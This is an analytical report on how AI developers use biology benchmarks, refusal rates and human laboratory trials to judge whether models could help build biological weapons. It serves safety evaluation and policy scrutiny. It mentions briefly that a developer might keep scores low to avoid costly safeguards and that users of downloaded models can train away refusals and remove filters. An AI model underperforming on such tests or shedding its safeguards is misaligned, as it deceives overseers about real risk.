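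xAI reports refusals separately from knowledge. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests in an internal test, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. On the most severe of a set of dual-use questions, which had no malicious intent but could be useful for weapons work, the refusal rate was 83.3% for Grok 4.5 and 90.7% for Grok 4.6.

In outside benchmarks of biology tasks carried out as an agent, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI presented this as a good balance because no other model in the comparison exceeded 50% on both measures. But Grok had refused every dangerous request in another test. Refusal rates, like knowledge scores, depend on the choice of questions, so no single rate could settle whether the model is safe to release.

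xAI's use of the scores became less clear over time. In 2025, it added filters in response to high scores and based release decisions on a refusal rate. In 2026, it cited both low enough scores and high refusal rates, without explaining which could have stopped a release. It also became vaguer about where it used the filters, which were on every product for Grok 4 but, xAI wrote, on "some deployment surfaces" for Grok 4.6.

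### Meta, Amazon and the companies that published nothing

Meta disclosed much less about Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. It reported that it had evaluated the models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but Ho and Berg found no details except that the work included red-teaming, so there were no scores to interpret. Meta had earlier run a text-based uplift trial for Llama 3.

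In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, if the company can't reduce the risk. It also promises not to release a model that gives significant uplift towards such a scenario. Whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario depends partly on what other companies' models can do, which helps explain why the preparedness report for Meta's Code World Model compared the model's WMDP-Bio score with those of models already available.

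Anthropic had ruled out comparisons with competitors' models in 2023, because companies could use one risky release to justify the next. The risk is greater for Meta, which let anyone download Llama 4 and Code World Model. People with their own copy of a model can train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. xAI relied on its model's refusals, but a company that releases models this way can't, so it needs better evidence about the model's knowledge.

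Ho and Berg's survey of eight companies did not include Amazon. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, sets a threshold similar to those of the other developers. A model reaches it if it gives interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards. Like Anthropic and Google, Amazon did not rely on benchmarks alone; when it assessed its Nova Premier model that year, it combined automated benchmarks with expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release.

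As of 13 June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no information from Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. xAI had said in a draft framework that it had "examined utilizing" four tests, but it had not said whether it used them. That August, xAI became the first of the four companies to publish results from such testing, for Grok 4.

Outside organisations can test models whose developers publish nothing. The research organisation RAND had tested more than 30 language models by mid-2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five in May 2024. But these tests were infrequent, and some published results don't name the models. Outsiders also often lack access before release, when a worrying score could still change the developer's decision.

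## Saturated tests and the move to open-ended tasks and human trials

In early 2023, AI models scored below human experts on most multiple-choice biology tests. By June 2025, when Ho and Berg plotted the scores, models clearly outscored the experts on most tests and were approaching full marks. The researcher Lenni Justen had collected many of those scores.

People call a test "saturated" when models outscore experts or when they approach full marks. Once models outscore experts, a developer can no longer use the test to rule out a dangerous capability, but can still use it to compare models until their scores approach the maximum. Models can pass the expert level long before that point.

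| Test | Expert average | Earlier scores | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | About 60% | Yi-34B, 76.3% (2024); Grok 4, 87% (August 2025) | Grok 4.6, 90.0% (August 2026) |
| LAB-Bench, multiple-choice | 79% on ProtocolQA | Claude Opus 4, human level or better on three of four parts (May 2025); Grok 4.5, 71.1% (July 2026) | Grok 4.6, 80.7% (August 2026) |
| VCT, multiple-select | 22.1% | o1, 35%, and o3, 44% (2025) | GPT-5.5, 52.0% (April 2026) |

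Models outscored experts on WMDP-Bio before any expert score had been published. Yi-34B scored 76.3% in the paper that introduced the test, while the human baseline in Ho and Berg's chart comes from a 2025 study by Dev and colleagues. Scores on WMDP-Bio are now close to the maximum as well, with Grok 4.5 at 90.9% and its successor at 90.0%. The test has 1,273 questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two models.

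LAB-Bench is harder to classify as saturated. Anthropic stopped treating it as a valid way to rule out biological risk in February 2025, but scores on its multiple-choice questions still differ between some models. Grok 4.6 scored almost 10 points higher than Grok 4.5.

VCT was too late to rule out risk from OpenAI's best models. By the time SecureBio published it in 2025, o1 and o3 were both on the market, and both beat the experts' average. But there is plenty of room at the top. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the highest score it had recorded. (xAI's figures of 65.5% and 67.4% for its newer models don't belong in this series, because xAI didn't specify the question format.)

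A model that beats the average expert may still score below some experts. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Gemini 3.1 Pro and later GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist who took the test. Nearly half the marks are still available, but a model can't rank any higher among the experts, and there are no human scores to help interpret a result of 60% or 80%.

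A high overall score can also hide differences between models on the hardest questions. Suppose all models get the same 80 of 100 questions right. If one model correctly answers 5 of the other 20 and another answers 15, their totals of 85 and 95 look similar, although the second model solved three times as many hard questions. Ellison and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. They found a harder set of tasks that still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk, so a developer that looks only at a saturated average could miss the most important change.

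### How the format moves the ceiling

o1 and o3 both scored 59% on single-select VCT questions, while the multiple-select version separated them, at 35% and 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% could be the point at which the easier version saturates. That seems low for a test with a maximum of 100%, but ChatGPT agent did no better three months later. Chance may have played a part too. With about 350 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost four points, so o3 could have been several points better than o1 without the test showing it.

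Multiple-select marking widens the gaps between good test-takers' scores. Under the simplifying assumptions that every question has five statements and that errors are independent, the experts' score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly, compared with 81% for o1, 85% for o3 and 88% for GPT-5.5. On this estimate, GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher than o3 by judging three more statements in every hundred correctly.

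The official score makes progress easier to see, but it also exaggerates models' lead over people. GPT-5.5 beats the experts by 30 points on the official score but only by about 14 points on single statements.

Harder test formats have only briefly let developers rule out dangerous biological capabilities. SecureBio has built two more tests modeled on VCT, one on essential molecular biology methods and one on a few especially worrying groups of human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and 64.7% respectively, outperforming every specialist on both tests, as earlier OpenAI models had. METR observes that models seem to beat most new benchmarks within months.

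Removing the answer options doesn't always make a test harder, either. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which specialised software suited a given biological task. Many scored around 80% with or without answer options. Every model did worse on separate questions that described a realistic project and left the model to work out what kind of tool it needed. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for refusals. The realism of the questions seems to have mattered more here than their format.

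### Open-ended questions

Open-ended questions, such as those in OpenAI's rewritten ProtocolQA, test whether a model can come up with an answer without being shown options. In SecureBio's World Class Bio, a grader checks that each answer includes certain points and avoids certain errors. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, below the older GPT-5.2 Pro's 63.2% but above every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions. So with this format too, developers can still compare models but can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

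Open-ended tests need people to grade the answers, which can take a long time. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, tried 1,010 open-ended prompts on one model and kept 942 of its answers. Fifteen experts each rated 200 to 400 of them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. That makes 3,000 to 6,000 readings, which would take 250 to 500 hours of specialists' time if each took five minutes. The work would have to be repeated for each new model.

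These ratings do contain information that a multiple-choice score lacks. An accurate but incomplete answer is less useful to an attacker than its accuracy suggests, and a user might reject a correct answer because it looks wrong.

Developers can use another AI model as the grader, which makes open-ended tests nearly as quick to run as multiple-choice ones, but they then have to check the grader. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried automated grading on step-by-step laboratory instructions and concluded that they needed a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy. They had trouble writing marking criteria for features such as the order of the steps.

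### Agentic tasks

In an agentic task, a model with a search engine and a programming environment can look up missing information, run code and correct its mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, notes that such tools can make a system more capable than the model alone, so a test without them can understate the capabilities a user would get.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tasks, which SecureBio built and several developers have used. In one, the model designs pieces of DNA that fit together. In another, it solves a design problem related to the screening of DNA orders, and in the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot. A computer marks the results against fixed criteria, so no human grader is needed.

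Experienced biologists who could also program averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in all ten runs of the DNA assembly task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot task. The best models have therefore reached the maximum score on these two tasks, but not yet on VCT. Models were weakest on the screening problem, which has no published method to follow.

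The human scores are probably lower than these experts could achieve. They had at most five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. Liu and colleagues analysed 34 attempts and excluded two incomplete ones, so the average attempt took nearly five hours, and many people must have reached or come close to the limit. Some of their mistakes were also programming errors, which don't show a lack of biological skill.

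Liu and colleagues also tested one task on a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's scripts, and a person passed error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than it had in the simulation, apparently because in the simulation it didn't always check its own work. For this task, the simulation understated what the model could do with a little human help.

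Refusals are a bigger problem for agentic tests than for exams about general biology, because the tasks look more dangerous. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at the screening problem, so their comparison with experts uses only the other two tasks. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often began with a refusal but then supplied part of the solution. If the tester gives such an answer zero, the score is too low. Leaving the answer out can also skew the score, because the remaining answers may come from the tasks that seemed most harmless.

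Testers also can't be sure they gave the model the right help. Lee and colleagues asked models to operate two biological design programs and gave the models increasing amounts of biological detail. The extra detail improved some results, but on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. Most failures came from mishandled data or mistakes in working unsupervised, which more biological detail wouldn't have fixed.

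### Trials on paper

Unlike these tests, text-based trials involve human users. People write a plan or answer questions with or without a model, and the trial measures whether they can get useful help from it. To get that help, they have to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

Anthropic's planning trials are the best-known example. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that people with Claude 4 models had produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures than people with only the internet. It added that a similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic attributes the difference between the two results to better models.

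These trials are fairly quick, but they can't show whether the author of a plan could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a large gap between describing a design and executing it, especially for people without relevant expertise.

### Trials in real laboratories

Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but even the participants who had only the internet did well. If nearly everyone succeeds without a model, a model can't raise the success rate by much, so the pilot was saturated in the same way as an exam that every model passes. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many believe, but acknowledged that the procedures were basic.

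Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot of similar size at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it. Even if o1 made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

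After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report three successes in the other group, although their account of the second attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do without expert help.

The researchers concluded that trials like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the groups will usually be too small. They would rather record in detail where people fail and how they use the model. During their own preparations, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

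### The Active Site trial

Anthropic helped pay for a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. This appears to be the trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025, which the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, had called in 2024 for a large randomised trial.

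The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

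The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI might therefore have been anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The trial was too hard for its participants, the opposite of the problem in Anthropic's pilot. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, and one more success in the AI group would have made the groups level. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would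 have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

Other results were somewhat more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and the dropouts may have differed between the groups. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

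After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The interval's upper end is just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable.

A modest effect on each task could compound over a long process. If three tasks were independent and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success in all three would be about 2.9 times as likely. The trial results don't show this, since the same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it does with bench work.

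METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, while building two of the multiple-choice tests cost $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. By these estimates, the cost gap between benchmarks and human trials is smaller than SecureBio describes, although benchmarks are still much cheaper to repeat.

Time is the more serious obstacle. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers would still run on every model. Under this plan, a released model could pose a higher risk for a few months before a trial showed that it needed stronger safeguards. METR acknowledges that this is tolerable only if the developer can still strengthen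 the safeguards, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

### What held the novices back

One reading of the trial is that practical skill is the real barrier and that text cannot replace it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

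Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They focused on the DNA assembly task, in which people first choose which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, a step they can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work.

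But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

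It's impossible to know how many of the others would have succeeded with the right pieces. The 29 may have been more careful, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the rest. People given better advice would also still have to complete the later tasks, and nearly everyone found virus production hard. Still, the reanalysis makes it risky to apply the trial's result to newer models.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. It argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial supports this argument only in part. More than half of the internet group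 succeeded at growing cells, far more than the organisers had expected, but about 94% of the participants failed to complete the full sequence in eight weeks.

### What benchmarks can prove

Sceptics think that biology benchmarks reveal little about real risk because they leave out the hardest parts of making a weapon. The best evidence for this view is the Active Site trial, in which participants who could use o3, a model that outscored nearly all virologists on VCT, were no more likely to finish than those who could not. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate the help novices get because experts write the questions. Experts describe a problem precisely and supply the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or recognise a bad answer.

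In the DNA assembly task, a model's high score on a closely related multiple-choice test did not mean that beginners would get reliable advice from it. LAB-Bench has a section on planning this kind of work, and Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had matched or beaten people on it. Many participants still ended up with the wrong pieces of DNA.

SecureBio agrees that researchers poorly understand the link between test scores and harm, and it lists further problems. A developer might keep a score low to avoid triggering costly safeguards, or the answers might have been in a model's training data. A model's abilities can also become useful quite suddenly, as happened with AI programming tools, while its scores rise smoothly. SecureBio still defends the tests because it considers the alternatives worse in practice. It argues that theoretical arguments convince few doubters and that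 laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

SecureBio proposes connecting benchmark results with evidence from human trials. If a trial shows that people failed because a model gave bad advice on a certain step, researchers can write a benchmark question about that step and put it to every new model. SecureBio calls such questions "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Rodriguez and colleagues have started this work. But SecureBio considers the Active Site trial the only one so far that was large enough, and one trial can't show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. Testing that would require at least a second trial with better models.

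In June 2025, before the trial had begun, Ho and Berg thought the evaluations made it plausible that models could help amateurs build a weapon, but provided no strong evidence that they could. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also predicted that laboratory trials might not settle the question, because a trial that supplies a laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, and one that lasts a few weeks gives participants less time and less reason to persist than a real attacker would have.

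This position has held up best. METR reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models. The reanalysis is a reason to raise those estimates again for 2026 models, but how much to raise them will be unknown until someone repeats the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed in September 2026.

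All three laboratory trials tested novices. Trained biologists need less help, but they can ask better questions and spot more of a model's errors, so the same model could be more useful to them. After conversing with GPT-5.5, SecureBio was more concerned about the model helping experts with sophisticated planning than about it helping beginners. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and when the task is to design something new, there is no established procedure to measure success against.

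## What scores are for once a developer assumes the capability may be present

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each put extra safeguards on a model because it might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. From then on, their case for releasing their best models rested on the safeguards. A developer needs low test scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the developer assumes the ability is there, it needs evidence that filters stop people from getting dangerous help through the product and that security stops them from stealing the model and running it without filters, neither of which a biology exam measures.

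Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 39.7% on VCT, well above the expert average. Anthropic wrote that the test was no longer valid for ruling out the capability and that it had included the result mostly to compare models. The company had not determined whether Sonnet 4.5 had reached the capability threshold, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't clearly rule that out.

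By June 2026, Anthropic was classing Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". It called the automated tests, including a VCT score of 56%, one indicator among several. Two months earlier, it had applied its known-weapons safeguards to Claude Mythos Preview even though a human trial had been reassuring. Biologists using that model wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered fewer than 1.8 notable.

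Anthropic still publishes the scores. Its line for the long virology tasks is still 80%.

| Model | VCT | Long virology tasks | Evidence on the higher threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 39.7% | 89%, 88% | Computational and creative biology tests | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 39.7% | 84%, 89% | Same | ASL-3 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 57.4% | 81%, 94% | Red-teaming, human trial, RNA design | Known-weapons safeguards, no general release |
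| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | 56% | 77%, 91% | Red-teaming, human trials, RNA design, prediction of virus assembly | Known-weapons safeguards; wider biology filters on Fable 5 |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 45% | 79%, above 80% | RNA design, prediction of virus assembly | Known-weapons safeguards |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (2026) | 58% | 81%, 87% | Red-teaming, planning exercise, RNA design, prediction of virus assembly | As for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

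The biological risk tests for Sonnet 4.5 still included LAB-Bench, with the old threshold of human-level performance on all four parts. By Sonnet 4.6 they no longer did, although LAB-Bench's figure-reading questions stayed in the chapter on general capabilities, where a high score is desirable.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3. Earlier versions required it to decide which AI Safety Level each model needed, so its system cards sorted tests into those that could rule a level out and those that could rule it in. Under version 3, Anthropic still has to address whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it also has to do more to assess overall risk. It does this in Risk Reports, which cover all its models and safeguards together and appear on their own schedule. If a new model is significantly more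 capable than those already covered, Anthropic must publish an explanation of how that model changes the assessment.

Anthropic kept its old score thresholds but renamed them. For Sonnet 4.5, a score above 80% on the long virology tasks counted as a rule-in, and 22.1% on VCT was the point at which a rule-out was no longer possible. Since Mythos Preview, the first model with a system card under version 3, Anthropic has called both benchmarks of "notable capability", and reaching one has no particular consequence.

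A good argument for the change is that weeks of testing whether a model is just above or just below a threshold are mostly wasted if it will get the same filters either way. Anthropic writes that it may go into less detail about a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place. The public also can't learn from a pass-or-fail verdict how well those safeguards work, which matters more once the company relies on them.

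But outsiders lose a threshold fixed in advance, which they could hold the company to even when the result was awkward. An overall judgement can accommodate almost any score. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its judgements about capability relied increasingly on subjective impressions rather than easily interpreted results. The verdicts can also be imprecise. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the remaining risk from known weapons as "low but still not negligible" in the summary and "very low but not negligible" in the conclusions, with the same safeguards in place.

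Outside review could make up for some of this. In version 3.2 (April 2026), Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Lighter safeguards for smaller models

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with lighter safeguards than Opus 4. It did not give Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5 these lighter safeguards. It ran only automated tests on each of them, with no human trials or expert red-teaming, and chose their safeguards by comparing them with models that already had those safeguards.

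Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower on VCT than Opus 4 (41.1%) and Opus 4.1 (42.9%) but did better than both on the long virology tasks. Anthropic judged the models similar enough to need the same protections. It then applied ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4.6 because that model performed at or below the level of Opus 4.6, which had them. Sonnet 5 received equivalent protections because it was broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6.

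Under these comparisons, a new model qualifies for lighter safeguards only if it is clearly weaker than the models Anthropic already treats with caution. Nobody has to establish that any of the models is dangerous. This approach is cautious, but cheap models keep improving, so fewer of them will qualify.

Once a developer assumes the capability may be present, misreading a test also has little effect. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 was above the rule-in thresholds on all three of its ASL-3 tests. But one was VCT, which could only rule a capability out. On another, about evading the screening of DNA orders, the model succeeded with 3 of 10 targets, when even the "low-concern" threshold required all 10. Anthropic would almost certainly have applied the same safeguards if it had described the results correctly.

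Because of their scores, the Sonnet models did not have to undergo more expensive testing. Under the policy in force in 2025, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable". This meant either a gain on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The developer therefore used automated tests to help decide whether to check what people could do with the model. The tests are not very good for this, because a model can get better at advising novices without scoring higher on an exam that experts wrote.

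Anthropic did give Sonnet 5 narrower biology protections than Fable 5. Three weeks before releasing Sonnet 5, it had put wider biology filters on Fable 5 to restrict help with frontier research. The Sonnet 5 card lists only the older kind of protection, against known weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 5 was comparable to Opus 4.8, which it had judged to give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop novel weapons.

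VCT fits that ranking, with 45% for Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8 and 56% for Mythos 5, but results were more mixed on the two tests meant for novel weapons. In one, a model uses a small set of measurements to predict how well other RNA sequences will work, then designs new ones. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Sonnet 5 scored below the 75th percentile of the human scores for design but above the 90th for prediction. In the other test, which involves predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble, it mostly did better than Opus 4.8. The claim that Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are comparable is plausible, but it's an overall impression from automated tests.

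### Ruling out help to experts

A test result could still change a decision at the higher threshold, because Anthropic continues to claim that its models haven't reached it. In 2025, this was the ASL-4 threshold, which covered help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic used a set of computational biology tasks to rule it out for Sonnet 4.5, and the model scored below the thresholds on those tasks. It also ran SecureBio's creative biology questions, but again treated them only as a weak signal.

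Anthropic's case for ruling out the capability was no longer clear-cut with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote in the summary that the model had not crossed the threshold on the computational tasks, but the detailed results showed that it had crossed the lower bound on three of the six. Anthropic also wrote in the summary that Sonnet 4.6 scored below earlier models on every test in this group, but its 59.3% on creative biology was higher than Opus 4.5's 52.4%. The remaining support for the rule-out was the comparison with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already placed below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that confident rule-outs were becoming harder.

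Two months later, Anthropic dropped both tests from the card for Mythos Preview. It had found problems with how the computational tasks were specified and scored, and it considered expert red-teaming a better source of evidence than the creative biology questions. It added that the dropped tests had played "only a very limited role" in earlier releases. That is hard to reconcile with the card for Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic named the computational tasks as its means of ruling out ASL-4.

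Most of the replacement evidence came from people working with the model. More than a dozen experts used Mythos Preview to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached the threshold. Nobody gave a 4, and the median was 2, which meant the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs each had up to 16 hours with the model to write a plan, and graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

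For Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "much less clear" than before. The strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, which suggested that the model had made up for the microbiologists' lack of expertise in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

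Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model helped. It also had only three teams on each side. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because it rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. For instance, it would carry out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. The company nevertheless put the wider filters on Fable 5, the public version.

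Anthropic had changed the threshold two weeks before the release. In April, a model met it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From 26 May, a model had to be able to stand in for scarce world-class specialists. Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably revise the wording, because a very literal reading would already have covered many models. But in June it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old definition. The new wording may have affected the verdict more than any of the tests did.

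No multiple-choice score was part of this argument. Anthropic lists VCT under known weapons, where it already assumes the capability may be present. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this assumption is why the company's assessment now centres on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

### Trends between models

VCT scores still separate some models. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, about nine points more than Opus 4.6 and 18 more than Sonnet 4.6. (Anthropic gives its models search tools for knowledge tests, so its figures may not be comparable with SecureBio's.)

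Smaller differences mean much less. When Anthropic updated its VCT set-up so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Opus 5 went from three points ahead to four points behind, although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't consider these deviations meaningful, and it is probably right. If so, the three-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 can't mean much either, nor can the two-point difference between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

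A falling score can be misleading too. On the first long virology task, Mythos 5 got 77%, less than Mythos Preview (81%) and Opus 4.7 (82%). Anthropic read Mythos 5's answers and found that they were shorter and often skipped small steps that earn marks, so it didn't treat the drop as a loss of ability. Discounting a low score this way is cautious, as long as the developer looks just as hard for flaws in the tests when a model does well.

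The thresholds also change. In June 2026, a model reached "high concern" on the screening test if it evaded all the screening methods for at least one of the ten targets. In the card for Mythos 5.1, the model had to meet every criterion for all ten targets on every method. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work in reality, so the stricter definition may never affect a decision.

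Anthropic used automated scores to check that the snapshots in its human trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview were comparable to the released models. For Mythos 5, it wrote that it had not directly compared the trial snapshot with the released model but expected them to be broadly similar. Multiple-choice tests could still provide this comparison with little effort.

### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

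SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 give an outside view of the same problem at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both outscored every specialist on VCT, but these results could only confirm the decision to add safeguards. OpenAI and Google had both added them the year before, and neither had named a test score as its main reason.

SecureBio worried more about experts than novices because GPT-5.5 tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical details. This probably makes the model less useful to novices, but an experienced person can do a lot with a good research direction. A test of troubleshooting knowledge can't detect this difference because it doesn't measure which information the model will give to which users.

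### Checking that safeguards block answers

A developer could give the same exam to a model with and without its safeguards and see how far the score falls. Most of these exams deliberately avoid hazardous questions, so the result is easy to misread. SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on VCT, but that doesn't indicate a weak safeguard if the model is supposed to answer those questions.

VCT scores also can't show whether the filters on Fable 5 and Opus work. Fable 5's wider filters are meant to withhold help with frontier research, and Opus has its own filters for known weapons. When the wider filters detect a restricted topic, the consumer apps pass the request to the latest Opus model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on VCT, so even if the filters caught every question on the test, the score would fall only from 56% to about 47%, still more than twice the expert average.

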